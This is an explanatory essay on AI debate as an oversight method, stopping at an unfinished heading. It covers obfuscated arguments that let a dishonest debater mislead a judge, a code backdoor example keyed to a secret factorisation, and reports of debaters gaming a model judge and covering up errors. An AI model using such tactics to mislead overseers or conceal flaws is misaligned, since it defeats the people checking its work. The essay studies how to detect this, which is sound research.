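Readers of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* discussed whether obfuscated arguments are possible only in special circumstances. One suggested that we may often be able to tell when they are possible, since the liar must spread the chance of error thinly over many subclaims. The reply was that weaker forms of obfuscation are common, for instance when someone asks for the best of something and Alice knows that more work would find a better answer. In most of these cases Bob wins if he can use more computation than Alice, so one could run the debate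 twice, giving each side the extra computation once, and see whether the verdict changes. This check fails for factoring because there is almost no partial progress between knowing nothing and knowing a factor. A debater with a thousand times its opponent's computing power is still nowhere near finding a factor of RSA-2048.

The judge's common sense therefore makes the example much less important in practice, but the example still rules out a general theorem. If a protocol lets the dishonest debater choose how to split a claim and makes the honest debater find the false part, it cannot guarantee the right verdict on every question, even within P.

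### Who has to produce the example

"RSA-2048 has a factor" is an existential claim, and one example proves it. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted 130 digits online with the words "divides RSA-260", a smaller challenge number. Peter Hall, who described the episode in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, could not establish how Lu had found them, and Lu's only explanation was "good old paper and pencil". But anyone could confirm the claim with a single division. An honest debater who has an example can prove an existential claim in the same way, regardless of how the example was found.

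"RSA-2048 has no factor" is a universal claim about all the candidates, so a single counterexample refutes it. A debater who knows a factor can easily refute the claim, but one who doesn't may have no hope of doing so. The claim that a factor exists is the negation of this one, so an honest debater needs the same unknown factor to defend the existential claim or refute the universal one.

The rules also affect what the honest side must produce. A protocol can require whoever says that an example exists to show one, or require whoever says that none exists to prove it with every step written out. The table compares these two rules when Alice makes the claim and Bob disputes it. RSA-2048 represents numbers whose factors nobody can find, and 97 represents primes.

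| Alice's claim | Honest side | Rule: show an example if you say one exists | Rule: give a proof if you say none exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential and true: "RSA-2048 has a factor" | Alice | Alice must find a factor. If she can't, completeness fails. | Alice only has to find the error in Bob's written proof. |
| Existential and false: "97 has a factor" | Bob | Bob only has to check the number Alice offers. | Bob must prove that 97 is prime. If he can't, soundness fails. |
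| Universal and true: "97 has no factor" | Alice | Alice only has to check the number Bob offers. | Alice must prove that 97 is prime. If she can't, completeness fails. |
| Universal and false: "RSA-2048 has no factor" | Bob | Bob must find a factor. If he can't, soundness fails. | Bob only has to find the error in Alice's written proof. |

When Alice makes a universal claim, the first rule puts soundness at risk and the second puts completeness at risk, so switching rules trades one kind of wrong verdict for the other. The liar's interval argument looks like the proof that the second rule demands, but its steps are not written out, so Bob still has to find a factor, as he would under the first rule.

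### "This code has no backdoor"

A backdoor is a hidden way into a program. The claim that a program has no backdoor is universal, because it means that no input lets an intruder in. Suppose Alice writes a login program with a line that admits anyone who types a prime factor of a certain 617-digit number. She made the number by multiplying two primes, so she knows what to type. She claims that the program has no backdoor.

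Under the first rule, Bob must show an input that opens the program. He can't, so Alice wins. Equal computing power does not help, because Alice needed only one multiplication to make the number and Bob would have to factor it. But Bob can prove that a working input exists by running Fermat's test on the number. If the judge accepts any short proof that a backdoor exists, instead of requiring the input itself, Bob wins easily. If the number had been prime, the line would have been harmless, and Alice could have proved that with a primality certificate.

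Ordinary code rarely comes with such neat proofs in either direction. A reviewer can't try every input, since even a program that reads only 64 bits has about 18 billion billion of them. If the judge instead requires Alice to prove that there is no backdoor, she loses with clean code whenever she can't find a proof. For training, rejecting clean code is a safer mistake than accepting a backdoor. The requirement also gives Alice a reason to write code whose safety she can demonstrate and to leave out the strange line. However, the judge then learns only whether Alice can prove that a program is free of backdoors, not whether it is.

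### Certificates for both answers

Later theorems on debate handle universal claims by covering only questions whose correct answer has a short certificate, whether it is yes or no. In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice first answers yes or no, then must support her answer by breaking the check of a certificate into subclaims. If only "yes" answers had certificates, an honest Alice would have nothing to break down when the answer was no.

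The definitions extend NP and coNP to include human judgement and a time limit. A language *L* is in NTIMEᴼ(*T*) if there is a checking procedure *M* that takes at most *T* steps, may put questions to the human-judgement oracle *O*, and satisfies

*x* ∈ *L* if and only if there is a proof *y*, at most *T* long, such that *M*ᴼ(*x*, *y*) = 1.

The class coNTIMEᴼ(*T*) has the same definition with *x* ∉ *L* in place of *x* ∈ *L*, so its "no" answers have the proofs. The main results of Brown-Cohen and colleagues concern the questions that belong to both:

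Γᴼ(*T*) = NTIMEᴼ(*T*) ∩ coNTIMEᴼ(*T*)

Primality is an example that requires no human judgement. A factor proves that a number is not prime. It is less obvious that a prime number also has a short certificate, since the certificate has to prove that none of the candidate factors divides it. Vaughan Pratt's *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (1975) gives one. For a prime *N*, it consists of a number *a* and a list of the primes that divide *N* − 1. The checker confirms that *a*ᴺ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by *N*, and that *a* to the power (*N* − 1)/*q* does not for any prime *q* on the list.

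For 97, the number *a* can be 5. Since 96 is 2⁵ × 3, the list contains 2 and 3. The checker divides by 97 and finds that 5⁹⁶ leaves a remainder of 1, 5⁴⁸ leaves 96 and 5³² leaves 35. Because only the first of these is 1, the powers of 5 go through 96 different remainders before repeating. None of these remainders shares a factor greater than 1 with 97, and only 96 remainders other than 0 are possible, so they include every number from 1 to 96. Therefore no number from 2 to 96 divides 97.

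Each listed prime needs its own certificate, as does each prime in that certificate, and so on down to 2. The numbers shrink so quickly that the whole certificate stays short. Its length grows roughly with the square of the number of digits in *N*.

### A certificate that nobody can find

Every prime has a Pratt certificate, but making one requires the prime factors of *N* − 1. If *N* − 1 is twice the product of two large primes, finding the certificate is as hard as breaking an RSA key. An honest debater can avoid this by using a different proof. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena published a method that decides in polynomial time whether any number is prime, and a transcript of that method serves as a certificate. An honest debater can also use a different proof for composite numbers. A factor of RSA-2048 would prove that it is composite, and nobody can find one, but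 the remainder from Fermat's test also proves it.

The liar's subclaims, such as "RSA-2048 has no factor below *X*", offer no such alternative. If this subclaim is false, a factor below *X* refutes it. If it is true, the two prime factors prove it, along with Pratt certificates showing that they are prime. The checker can see that both are at least *X*, and RSA-2048 has no other factors. The subclaim therefore belongs to the class with short certificates for both answers, but neither debater can settle it, because producing either certificate means finding the factors.

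Restricting debate to questions with two-sided certificates thus ensures that a certificate exists for the honest side to present, but not that the honest side can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore add further conditions for completeness, one of which is that Alice must be able to find a decomposition in which she can answer the subclaims correctly. To deal with a dishonest Alice who claims abilities she lacks, Brown-Cohen and Irving had earlier considered letting Bob test her on numbers whose factors he already knows.

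### Deciding and finding

For many problems, a debater that can give correct yes-or-no answers can also find certificates. Suppose a debater can always tell whether any setting of a logical formula's variables makes it true. To find such a setting, the debater fixes the first variable as true and asks whether the remaining variables can still be set to make the formula true. If not, the first variable must be false. The debater then does the same for each remaining variable, so a formula with 100 variables takes about 100 questions. A debater can find a factor in the same way, by repeatedly asking "Is there one below *X*?"

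Answering "Is there a factor below *X*?" for different values of *X* leads to the factors. As far as anyone knows, answering "Is this number composite?" doesn't help find them, so a debater could be perfectly reliable on that question and be no closer to factoring anything.

*The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (1994), by Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser, constructs a problem in NP for which no polynomial-time method can find certificates, even when given correct yes-or-no answers about any instance. The proof assumes that in double-exponential time, machines that may guess a certificate can solve more problems than machines that may not. Under similar assumptions, the paper also finds problems in NP for which a prover who can always determine the right answer, but otherwise has only polynomial time, cannot convince a sceptical checker of a "yes" answer through dialogue.

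The dialogue has one prover, and adding an opponent who runs in polynomial time would not help. The checker could run the opponent's program itself, as in the argument that limits bounded debaters to MA, so a successful debate would become a successful dialogue with one prover. An opponent who also had the special ability to decide the problem might help, since the checker could not imitate it.

Bellare and Goldwasser built these problems for the proof, and the problems do not resemble questions anyone would put to an AI system. But they conflict with Barnes and Christiano's goal for debate, which was to favour the correct answer whenever a model can find it efficiently. On such a problem, a model could answer every question correctly yet be unable to prove the "yes" answers.

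## Physics puzzles argued by human debaters

Researchers found the obfuscated argument problem in debates between people about physics. Barnes and Christiano reported it in December 2020, after more than a year of trials at OpenAI in which people stood in for the AI systems. The debaters were researchers and paid contractors. In each debate, one argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a wrong answer with any tactic the rules allowed. The judges were online workers who knew less physics than the debaters.

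Many of the early judges were careless, so the team began screening them. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement kept out people who could have solved the puzzles without a debate.

The puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one example given by Barnes and colleagues, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the cube melts. It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water. A 900-gram cube displaces 900 grams of water and melts into 900 grams of water, which fills the same space.

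The team chose puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong, that the debaters understood well, and that no single decisive argument could settle. It wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Informal debates were unreliable even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them.

### Rules against evasion and ambiguity

In informal debates the dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions, pretend to misunderstand them or change the subject. The team therefore introduced a structured format in which each debater supports an answer with a few subquestions and their answers, and may propose different answers to the opponent's subquestions. The next round covers only one of these disagreements, and whoever wins the final round wins the debate.

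A debater loses a small part of their score each time they choose which disagreement to pursue. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can lose points several times and regain them on reaching it, but a dishonest debater attacking a correct argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to find.

Debaters could also exploit ambiguous words. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement doesn't change, or the ice alone, whose displacement grows without making any water spill. The debater used whichever meaning suited the step under attack. The remedy was cross-examination, which involves asking an earlier copy of the debater what the statement meant. Since people can't be copied, Barnes and Christiano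 suggest asking a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement.

All these rules help an honest debater who knows which part of the opposing argument is wrong. Barnes had already found a case where the honest debater didn't know this, while playing both sides of a puzzle about two pipes that squirt water. Without friction, both pipes had to squirt equally far, because otherwise it would be possible to build a perpetual motion machine. But by Bernoulli's principle, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, which seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure that this second argument was wrong but could not find the flaw. A judge might well have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. But the judge would then have been weighing two whole arguments against each other, which is hard for a non-expert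 and is what the structured format was meant to avoid.

### The dishonest argument trees

Barnes and Christiano published trees of dishonest arguments for three puzzles, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each tree begins with the wrong answer and splits it into subquestions whose dishonest answers together imply it. In one tree, answering "yes" to two subquestions is meant to establish the answer "It speeds up". It was unclear at the early branches which half of the tree contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than to check every node. A reader noticed that in the ball puzzle the honest debater doubted every component equally, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

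The argument for "91 is prime" from formal logic has the same structure in an exact form. With the unsettled statements *A*, *B* and *C*, the liar's four claims after two levels of splitting are:

1. If *B*, then *A*.
2. If claim 1 is true, then *A*.
3. If *C*, then (if *A*, then 91 is prime).
4. If claim 3 is true, then (if *A*, then 91 is prime).

Which one is false depends on *A*, *B* and *C*, which are unrelated and each as likely to be true as false:

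| *A* | The statement that matters next | False claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | *B* is true | 1 | 1/4 |
| False | *B* is false | 2 | 1/4 |
| True | *C* is true | 3 | 1/4 |
| True | *C* is false | 4 | 1/4 |

Each further split doubles the number of claims and still leaves only one false, so there are 2ᵏ claims after *k* levels. An honest debater has to guess the right half at every level, so the chance of reaching the false claim is

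1/2 × 1/2 × … × 1/2 = 1/2ᵏ

which is about 3% after five levels. A judge who instead inspects *m* of the claims at random finds the false one with probability *m*/2ᵏ. Finding it nine times out of ten after five levels would mean inspecting 29 of the 32 claims.

A physics argument may contain several errors. Barnes and colleagues point out, for a similar example about counting, that each blind choice between two halves loses the chance to catch about half of the remaining errors. If there are eight errors at the start, about one can still be caught after three choices, and the honest debater will probably miss that one too if the tree goes much deeper.

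### Why the honest arguments looked no better

For comparison, Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees of honest arguments. Each had around 30 nodes, with less than half of the tree expanded. An honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 nodes and had reached the bottom in only one branch. One of its nodes would probably have lost the debate, because its author had not thought about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. To repair the argument, the author would have had to discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

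The two sides barely disagreed about the claims at the bottom of the honest trees. Their widest disagreement was over a claim that the honest debater considered practically certain and the dishonest debater gave a 96% probability. Doubts this small are enough to undermine a long argument, such as the plan that needs a "yes" on all 100 judgements.

Small differences in probability are also hard to judge. The debates used a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose the rule is logarithmic, and the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% probability while the dishonest one gives it 96%. The honest debater then scores about 0.04 more than the opponent if the claim is true (ln(0.999/0.96)) and about 3.7 less if it is false (ln(0.04/0.001)). A judge should therefore favour the honest debater only if the claim seems at least 98.9% likely to be true. Barnes and Christiano found that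 their judges would often have needed to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

The debaters usually had shorter reasons for their own beliefs, but these rested on experience. In an interview with Filan (2021), host of the podcast AXRP, Barnes imagined a debater who has found that analysing a problem through conservation of energy tends to work better than adding up the forces. The opponent claims to have found the opposite. Neither can prove it, and the judge cannot go through all the problems that each has solved. The honest debater must then either defend the intuition or write out the argument without the shortcut, which makes it as long and fragile as the dishonest one. (Barnes and Christiano were looking for a separate method to handle knowledge of this kind.)

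### Could the honest side debate whether an argument is suspicious?

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post proposed that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The respondent agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would work. An expert may find an argument suspicious because approaching the problem that way feels messy, but that feeling is hard to justify in a debate. The dishonest debater only needs an argument that doesn't look suspicious to the judge.

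The dishonest debater can make the same accusation, as in the dispute over RSA-2048. The new debate needs evidence that distinguishes the two arguments, and in the physics puzzles the honest side had little such evidence.

The proposal is more promising when the judge has some feel for the subject. Barnes told Filan that an odd argument about mechanics might look fishy, since arguments from energy are generally simpler, but that Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument in quantum physics looked like. Debate is meant for subjects that the judge doesn't understand, so this is a serious limit. The proposal could also succeed if the honest debater can show that a competent opponent would have found any flaw in the honest argument, as with the short proof that a primality test works.

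One could test this by asking other physicists to tell the two kinds of tree apart. If they could not do so either, there would be little point in asking a lay judge to try. A reader asked whether anyone had shown the transcripts to other experts, and the answer was "not systematically".

### How strong the evidence is

This study was exploratory, and Barnes and Christiano don't say in what share of debates an obfuscated argument misled the judge. They report that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying. In the interview with Filan four months later, Barnes said that the team "haven't robustly experimentally shown" this. They had come up with a number of such arguments, looked at them and concluded that a debater could get good at making them with practice.

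An error rate from these puzzles would be hard to apply elsewhere, because the team picked questions on which debate was likely to struggle. Experiments with human debaters might also understate the problem of obfuscated arguments, since Barnes and Christiano suggest that AI systems could be better than people at constructing them. The published trees are good evidence that the problem can occur in ordinary language, without any cryptography, but they can't show how common it is.

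### What later experiments tested

The problem remains central to plans for using debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists obfuscated arguments as the primary reason debate's answers might differ from those of the full reasoning process it is meant to approximate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes avoiding them as an area of active research. Experiments since 2020 have mostly tested other things.

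The closest successor to the physics puzzle experiments is *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debating team, debated questions about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. The debaters could show the judge short, verified quotations. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

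Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Only about one of the roughly two dozen debates with a wrong verdict was hard for even an attentive judge to follow. But stories offer little room for obfuscation, because a quotation can settle many disputes and an honest debater can reread the whole text, which averaged about 28,000 characters. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the dishonest debaters may also have overlooked strong strategies. The 84% accuracy falls short of the 90% that the physics team wanted, although some questions were ambiguous and Michael and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%.

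Hidden stories have become a common setting for debate experiments because repeatable tests with a real gap in expertise are hard to design, as the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead used little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The experiment tested whether debate can correct people's prior beliefs, and each debater had three turns of about 100 words, which is too short for an argument like those in the physics trees.

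*FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides solutions to difficult problems, and experts have marked the errors in these solutions. Researchers can use the marked errors to check whether a debater has found a real flaw or only persuaded the judge that there is one. Weak debaters may miss some of these flaws, but an expert has already found each of them, so the solutions do not test obfuscation.

Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton train models on competition mathematics. Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it and a language model judges the exchange. Without Bob, rewarding Alice according to the judge's opinion of her solution led to lower accuracy than rewarding correct answers directly. Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap. Bob also learned to write in capital letters about catastrophic flaws,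 and in preliminary runs accuracy collapsed unless the team limited the length of his criticism. These results reveal little about obfuscation, because Alice writes out solutions to problems of modest size and a capable Bob can usually redo the work. The length limit could matter for obfuscation, though, because Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that it may also cut out substantive criticism and let subtle flaws through.

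In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to withstand obfuscated arguments. Bob's probabilities did not reliably improve, and Alice's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. The models failed to learn the game even though Guan and Hou kept the argument trees shallow and did not include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment could not show whether the protocol resists obfuscation.

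Such studies could also miss the problem for a statistical reason. Michael and colleagues compared 154 human debates with 96 sessions with a single human expert, and the difference of ten percentage points was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). A study that needs so many sessions has to keep them short, and theirs averaged about 1,000 words, whereas obfuscation is most likely in long arguments. Barnes and colleagues had deliberately chosen to run a few intensive debates without a baseline, and to require that judges almost always be right. To get the error rate that the 2020 study lacks, researchers could repeat that approach with well-trained judges and determined dishonest debaters, and record how often a flaw that nobody could locate decided the verdict.

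## Do most studies support a drug? Arguments that survive some wrong evidence

The dishonest arguments about physics worked because one wrong step hidden among dozens was enough to support a false conclusion. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in those experiments may have used the wrong tactics and might have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

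Some questions can be settled by arguments that hold even if some of the evidence is wrong. Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 published studies of a drug support it, and she counts 66 in favour. One bad study among the 66 would not overturn her conclusion. At least 17 of them must be bad for it to be false, so anyone who checks a few at random will probably find one. Li and colleagues used this observation to design a debate protocol in which Bob never has to know which studies are bad.

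### How far errors can spread

The protocol works for arguments that meet a stability condition, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced for prover-estimator debate. Stability limits how much errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

In symbols, let *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*_q) be the correct answers to the *q* subclaims, and let *f* be the aggregator, the rule that turns these answers into the conclusion. Let *z*′ be a randomly produced set of answers that may contain errors. A step is ρ-stable if the following holds for every ε > 0 and every way of producing *z*′:

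if P(*z*′ᵢ ≠ *z*ᵢ) ≤ ε for every *i*, then P(*f*(*z*′) ≠ *f*(*z*)) ≤ ρ · ε

The errors may coincide in any pattern, so the most damaging pattern determines ρ. When 66 of 99 studies support the drug, the most damaging pattern is for exactly 17 of those 66, chosen at random, to be wrong. Each supporting study is then wrong with probability 17/66, or about 26%, but the conclusion is wrong every time. So ρ is at least 66/17, or about 3.9. If this pattern occurs only occasionally, so that each supporting study is wrong with probability 1%, the conclusion is wrong about 3.9% of the time.

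If only 50 studies support the drug, one error overturns the majority. If a debater picks one of those 50 at random and gets it wrong, each has a 2% chance of being the error, but the conclusion is wrong every time, so ρ is at least 50.

### Finding the smallest ρ

To show that no other pattern does more damage, one needs a way of comparing all of them. Query complexity, the study of how many input bits a method must read, already had one. Call a set *B* of subclaims sensitive if reversing the answers in *B*, and no others, changes the conclusion. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that one can spread over the sensitive sets without putting more than 1 on any subclaim:

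maximise Σ *w*_B over all sensitive sets *B*,
where every *w*_B ≥ 0 and, for each subclaim *i*, the weights of the sets containing *i* add up to at most 1

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under constraints that are themselves sums. Every linear program has a dual with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts weights on the subclaims instead of the sets:

minimise *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*_q,
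where every *t*ᵢ ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive set *B*, the weights of the subclaims in *B* add up to at least 1

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this value is the smallest ρ for which the step is stable. Suppose a source of errors reverses exactly the answers in *B* with probability P(*B*). The chance that subclaim *i* is wrong is the sum of P(*B*) over the sets containing *i*, and the definition of stability requires this to be at most ε. The chance that the conclusion is wrong is the sum of P(*B*) over the sensitive sets. Dividing each P(*B*) by ε gives weights that satisfy the constraints of the first program, so their total is at most its optimum, and the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ε times that optimum. Conversely, multiplying the optimal weights by a small ε gives the probabilities for a source of errors that reaches this limit.

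For a majority vote, both programs are easy to solve. Let *k* be the number of studies in favour and *m* the number that would have to change sides to overturn the majority. With 99 studies, *m* = *k* − 49. Every sensitive set contains at least *m* supporting studies, so a weight of 1/*m* on each supporting study satisfies the dual, and these weights add up to *k*/*m*. In the first program, we can give equal weight to every set of *m* supporting studies, chosen so that the sets containing any given study have total weight 1. Each set covers *m* of the *k* studies, so the total is again *k*/*m*. Since the two totals agree, neither can be improved, and ρ = *k*/*m*. This is 66/17 when 66 studies are in favour and 50 when 50 are.

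If the weights had to be whole numbers, the first program would count how many sensitive sets fit without overlapping. For 66 supporting studies the answer is three, since three sets of 17 use 51 of them. The dual would count how many studies someone must check to be certain of the majority, which is 50. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) show in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* that the fractional value always lies between these two counts. Here it is much closer to three than to 50, because a checker who accepts some risk of error can check only a sample of the studies.

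A single error can change the answer even when ρ is low. If three of five studies support a drug, one error overturns the majority, yet ρ is only 3. The error is still easy to look for, because there are just three studies to check.

### The protocol

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the aggregator, the number of levels *d* and a limit on ρ. Alice states her answer to the main question. At each level, the debate then proceeds as follows:

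1. Alice splits the current claim into *q* subclaims and answers each of them. If her answers do not lead to what she said about the current claim, she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual program for Alice's split and her answers. If the result is above the limit, the step is too sensitive and she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, choosing subclaim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/(*t*₁ + … + *t*_q). The debate continues with that subclaim and Alice's answer to it.

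After *d* levels, the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge directly. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer to it.

With 99 studies and a limit of 4, Alice must count at least 66 in favour, because 65 would give 65/16, slightly more than 4. Bob then gives each of the 66 the same weight and picks one at random. Li and colleagues round the value for a two-thirds majority to 4, which is exact when the number of studies is very large.

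### Why a false answer gets caught

Suppose that Alice's answer to the current claim is false and that she passes both checks. Let *B* be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. Correcting exactly those answers would lead to the true conclusion, which differs from hers, so *B* is a sensitive set. The dual weights in *B* therefore add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most ρ. The chance that Bob picks one of the wrong answers is

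(Σ *t*ᵢ over *B*) / (Σ *t*ᵢ over all subclaims) ≥ 1/ρ

If he does, Alice starts the next level with another false answer, and the same reasoning applies. The chance that her answers stay false through all *d* levels, or that she fails a check on the way, is at least

1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ = ρ^−d

In the first case the person at the end contradicts her, so she loses either way. The bound holds for every false answer and every strategy Alice could use, however much computing power she has.

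Suppose the claim about each study depends in the same way on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 questions that a person can answer. (Real studies don't divide so neatly.) This gives 99³, or 970,299, questions at the bottom. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, one run of the debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64. The chance that *N* runs all fail to catch Alice is at most (63/64)ᴺ, which falls below 1% at *N* = 293.

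A person answers at most one question per run, so at most 293 human answers replace 970,299 judgements. Alice has to answer 3 × 99 = 297 subclaims per run, or about 87,000 over all 293 runs. Doubly-efficient debate, the protocol from the literature review, would need only one human answer if people always answer the same way, but Alice would have to write out all 970,299 judgements in the argument. Li and colleagues' protocol therefore uses more human answers to save computation for the debaters.

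The saving shrinks quickly as the majority narrows. The table shows how many runs are needed for 99% detection over three levels, assuming the vote is equally close at every level and the limit is just high enough to allow a vote that close.

| Studies in favour, of 99 | Changes that overturn the majority | ρ | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 34 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 268 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.45 | 746 |
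| 50 | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |

In the last row, sampling requires more than half as many human answers as asking every question. Li and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for protocols that treat human judgement as a black box, so a better sampling method would not help much.

### What an honest Alice needs

Completeness has three conditions: Alice must be able to find a split for every claim that comes up, she must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and each split must have a ρ within the limit when the answers are correct. If all three hold, she passes both checks at every level and the person at the end agrees with her, so she wins every run whichever subclaims Bob picks.

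The third condition excludes some true answers. With a limit of 4, Alice can defend "most studies support the drug" if at least 66 do, and "most do not" if at most 33 do. If the number is between 34 and 65, one of the answers is true but an honest Alice can't defend it. Everyone could agree on a higher limit, but that would require more runs.

The second condition is stricter than it may seem. Suppose that 65 of 66 studies support the drug and Alice has misjudged the other one. Her conclusion is true, and her argument is stable because one error does not change the conclusion. But if Bob picks the misjudged study and Alice answers the smaller claims about it correctly, her answers contradict what she said earlier and she loses. Bob picks that study in one run out of 66, so over 293 runs she will almost certainly lose at least once. A liar who spreads false answers as thinly as possible loses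 about one run in 59, so the judge could hardly tell Alice from the liar by counting losses.

Alice would do better to defend her mistake. If she supports the misjudged study with a false bare majority at each remaining level, she loses only about one run in 1,000. Rewarding wins could therefore teach a mostly truthful debater to cover up small errors. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that an honest Alice makes no errors.

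### Honesty as a dominant strategy

A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. Under the three conditions, honesty is dominant for Alice because it wins every run against every Bob, so she doesn't need to predict how Bob will play. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the strategy that defeats a dishonest Alice depends on how she plays, which makes training harder.

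Li and colleagues also call the prescribed strategy dominant for Bob, which is not strictly true of a single run. If Bob happens to know which study is forged, he does better to pick it than to sample. But after 293 runs, sampling catches a false answer at least 99% of the time, so no other strategy can improve his chances by more than one percentage point. If Alice is honest and meets the conditions, nothing Bob does can make her lose.

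For training to work, honesty must be the dominant strategy and its advantage must be detectable in the reward. Alice may give a false answer and still win 63 out of 64 single runs. Honesty earns more on average, but training on one run per question would provide little evidence of this. Training therefore needs either many runs per question or a very large number of questions to detect the small advantage.

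### What happens to the factoring argument

Suppose the liar in the RSA-2048 debate claims that none of a million intervals contains a factor. Reversing any one of these answers overturns the conclusion, so ρ is a million. Bob rejects the step without needing to look for a factor or even to know that RSA-2048 is composite.

The liar could instead split the range in two each time. Both subclaims must hold, so ρ is 2, which is within the limit. But reaching a single candidate takes about 1,024 levels, and the debate has three. With at most four intervals per split, three levels produce at most 64 intervals, each containing more than 10³⁰⁶ candidates. No person can judge directly whether such an interval contains a factor, so the liar has no valid way to end the argument.

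If the rules allowed 1,024 levels, every step would pass, but the guarantee would be worthless because Bob would almost never follow the false half to the end. The limit on ρ therefore protects the judge only if the number of levels is also kept low enough that ρ^d runs are feasible.

The same check rejects honest arguments in which every step must hold, including the long written proof that RSA-2048 is composite. Stability identifies arguments in which a false conclusion requires so many false subclaims that sampling will find one, but it does not distinguish true arguments from false ones.

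### Does the judge accept the vote?

Everything so far assumes that the answers to the subclaims settle the question. Li and colleagues require the aggregator to give the right conclusion whenever it receives the right answers, and they assume that people can easily verify this. The question "Do most studies support the drug?" meets the requirement by definition, but "Does the drug work?" may not.

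The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, calls it unacceptable to count how many studies found a statistically significant benefit (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*). Two studies may find the same effect, but if one had too few patients for the result to be significant, only the other counts in the drug's favour. When studies are small, adding more of them can even make such a count less likely to detect a real effect.

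For example, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which sees the results of all such trials before approving a drug, judged 15 positive and 15 negative, so there was no majority in the drugs' favor. But in the FDA's pooled data, patients on the drugs improved more than those on placebo, by 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.30). A debate about whether most of the trials supported the drugs would correctly end in "no", but a judge who concluded from this that the drugs don't work would be wrong.

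McKenzie and Brennan do accept counting how many studies point towards benefit and how many towards harm, whether or not the results are statistically significant. They recommend this only when reviewers lack the data for a meta-analysis, because it ignores how large the effects and the studies are.

The protocol also works when studies have different numbers of votes. Suppose that one large trial has 20 votes and 80 small ones have one each, and that the drug needs more than 50 of the 100 votes. The large trial and 40 small ones support it, giving it 60 votes. Losing 10 votes would overturn the result, so reversing either the large trial or any 10 of the 40 supporting small ones is enough. The optimal dual weights are 1 for the large trial and 1/10 for each supporting small one. They add up to 5, so ρ = 5, and Bob picks the large trial, which matters more to the result, a fifth of the time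 and each supporting small one a fiftieth of the time.

Retractions give some indication of how often real reviews would pass such a test. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the trials that journals had since retracted. The effect changed direction in 8.4% of them and gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. Meta-analyses with few studies were more fragile. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* mentions an extreme case in which leaving out two publications removed the evidence that ivermectin reduced deaths from COVID-19.

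These figures are encouraging for debate, since most conclusions kept their direction after the bad evidence was removed. But Xu and colleagues measured the effect of errors people had already found, whereas ρ depends on the most damaging errors possible. The conclusion of a meta-analysis can stay the same when a small trial is retracted and still depend entirely on one large trial.

### Can Bob find the weights?

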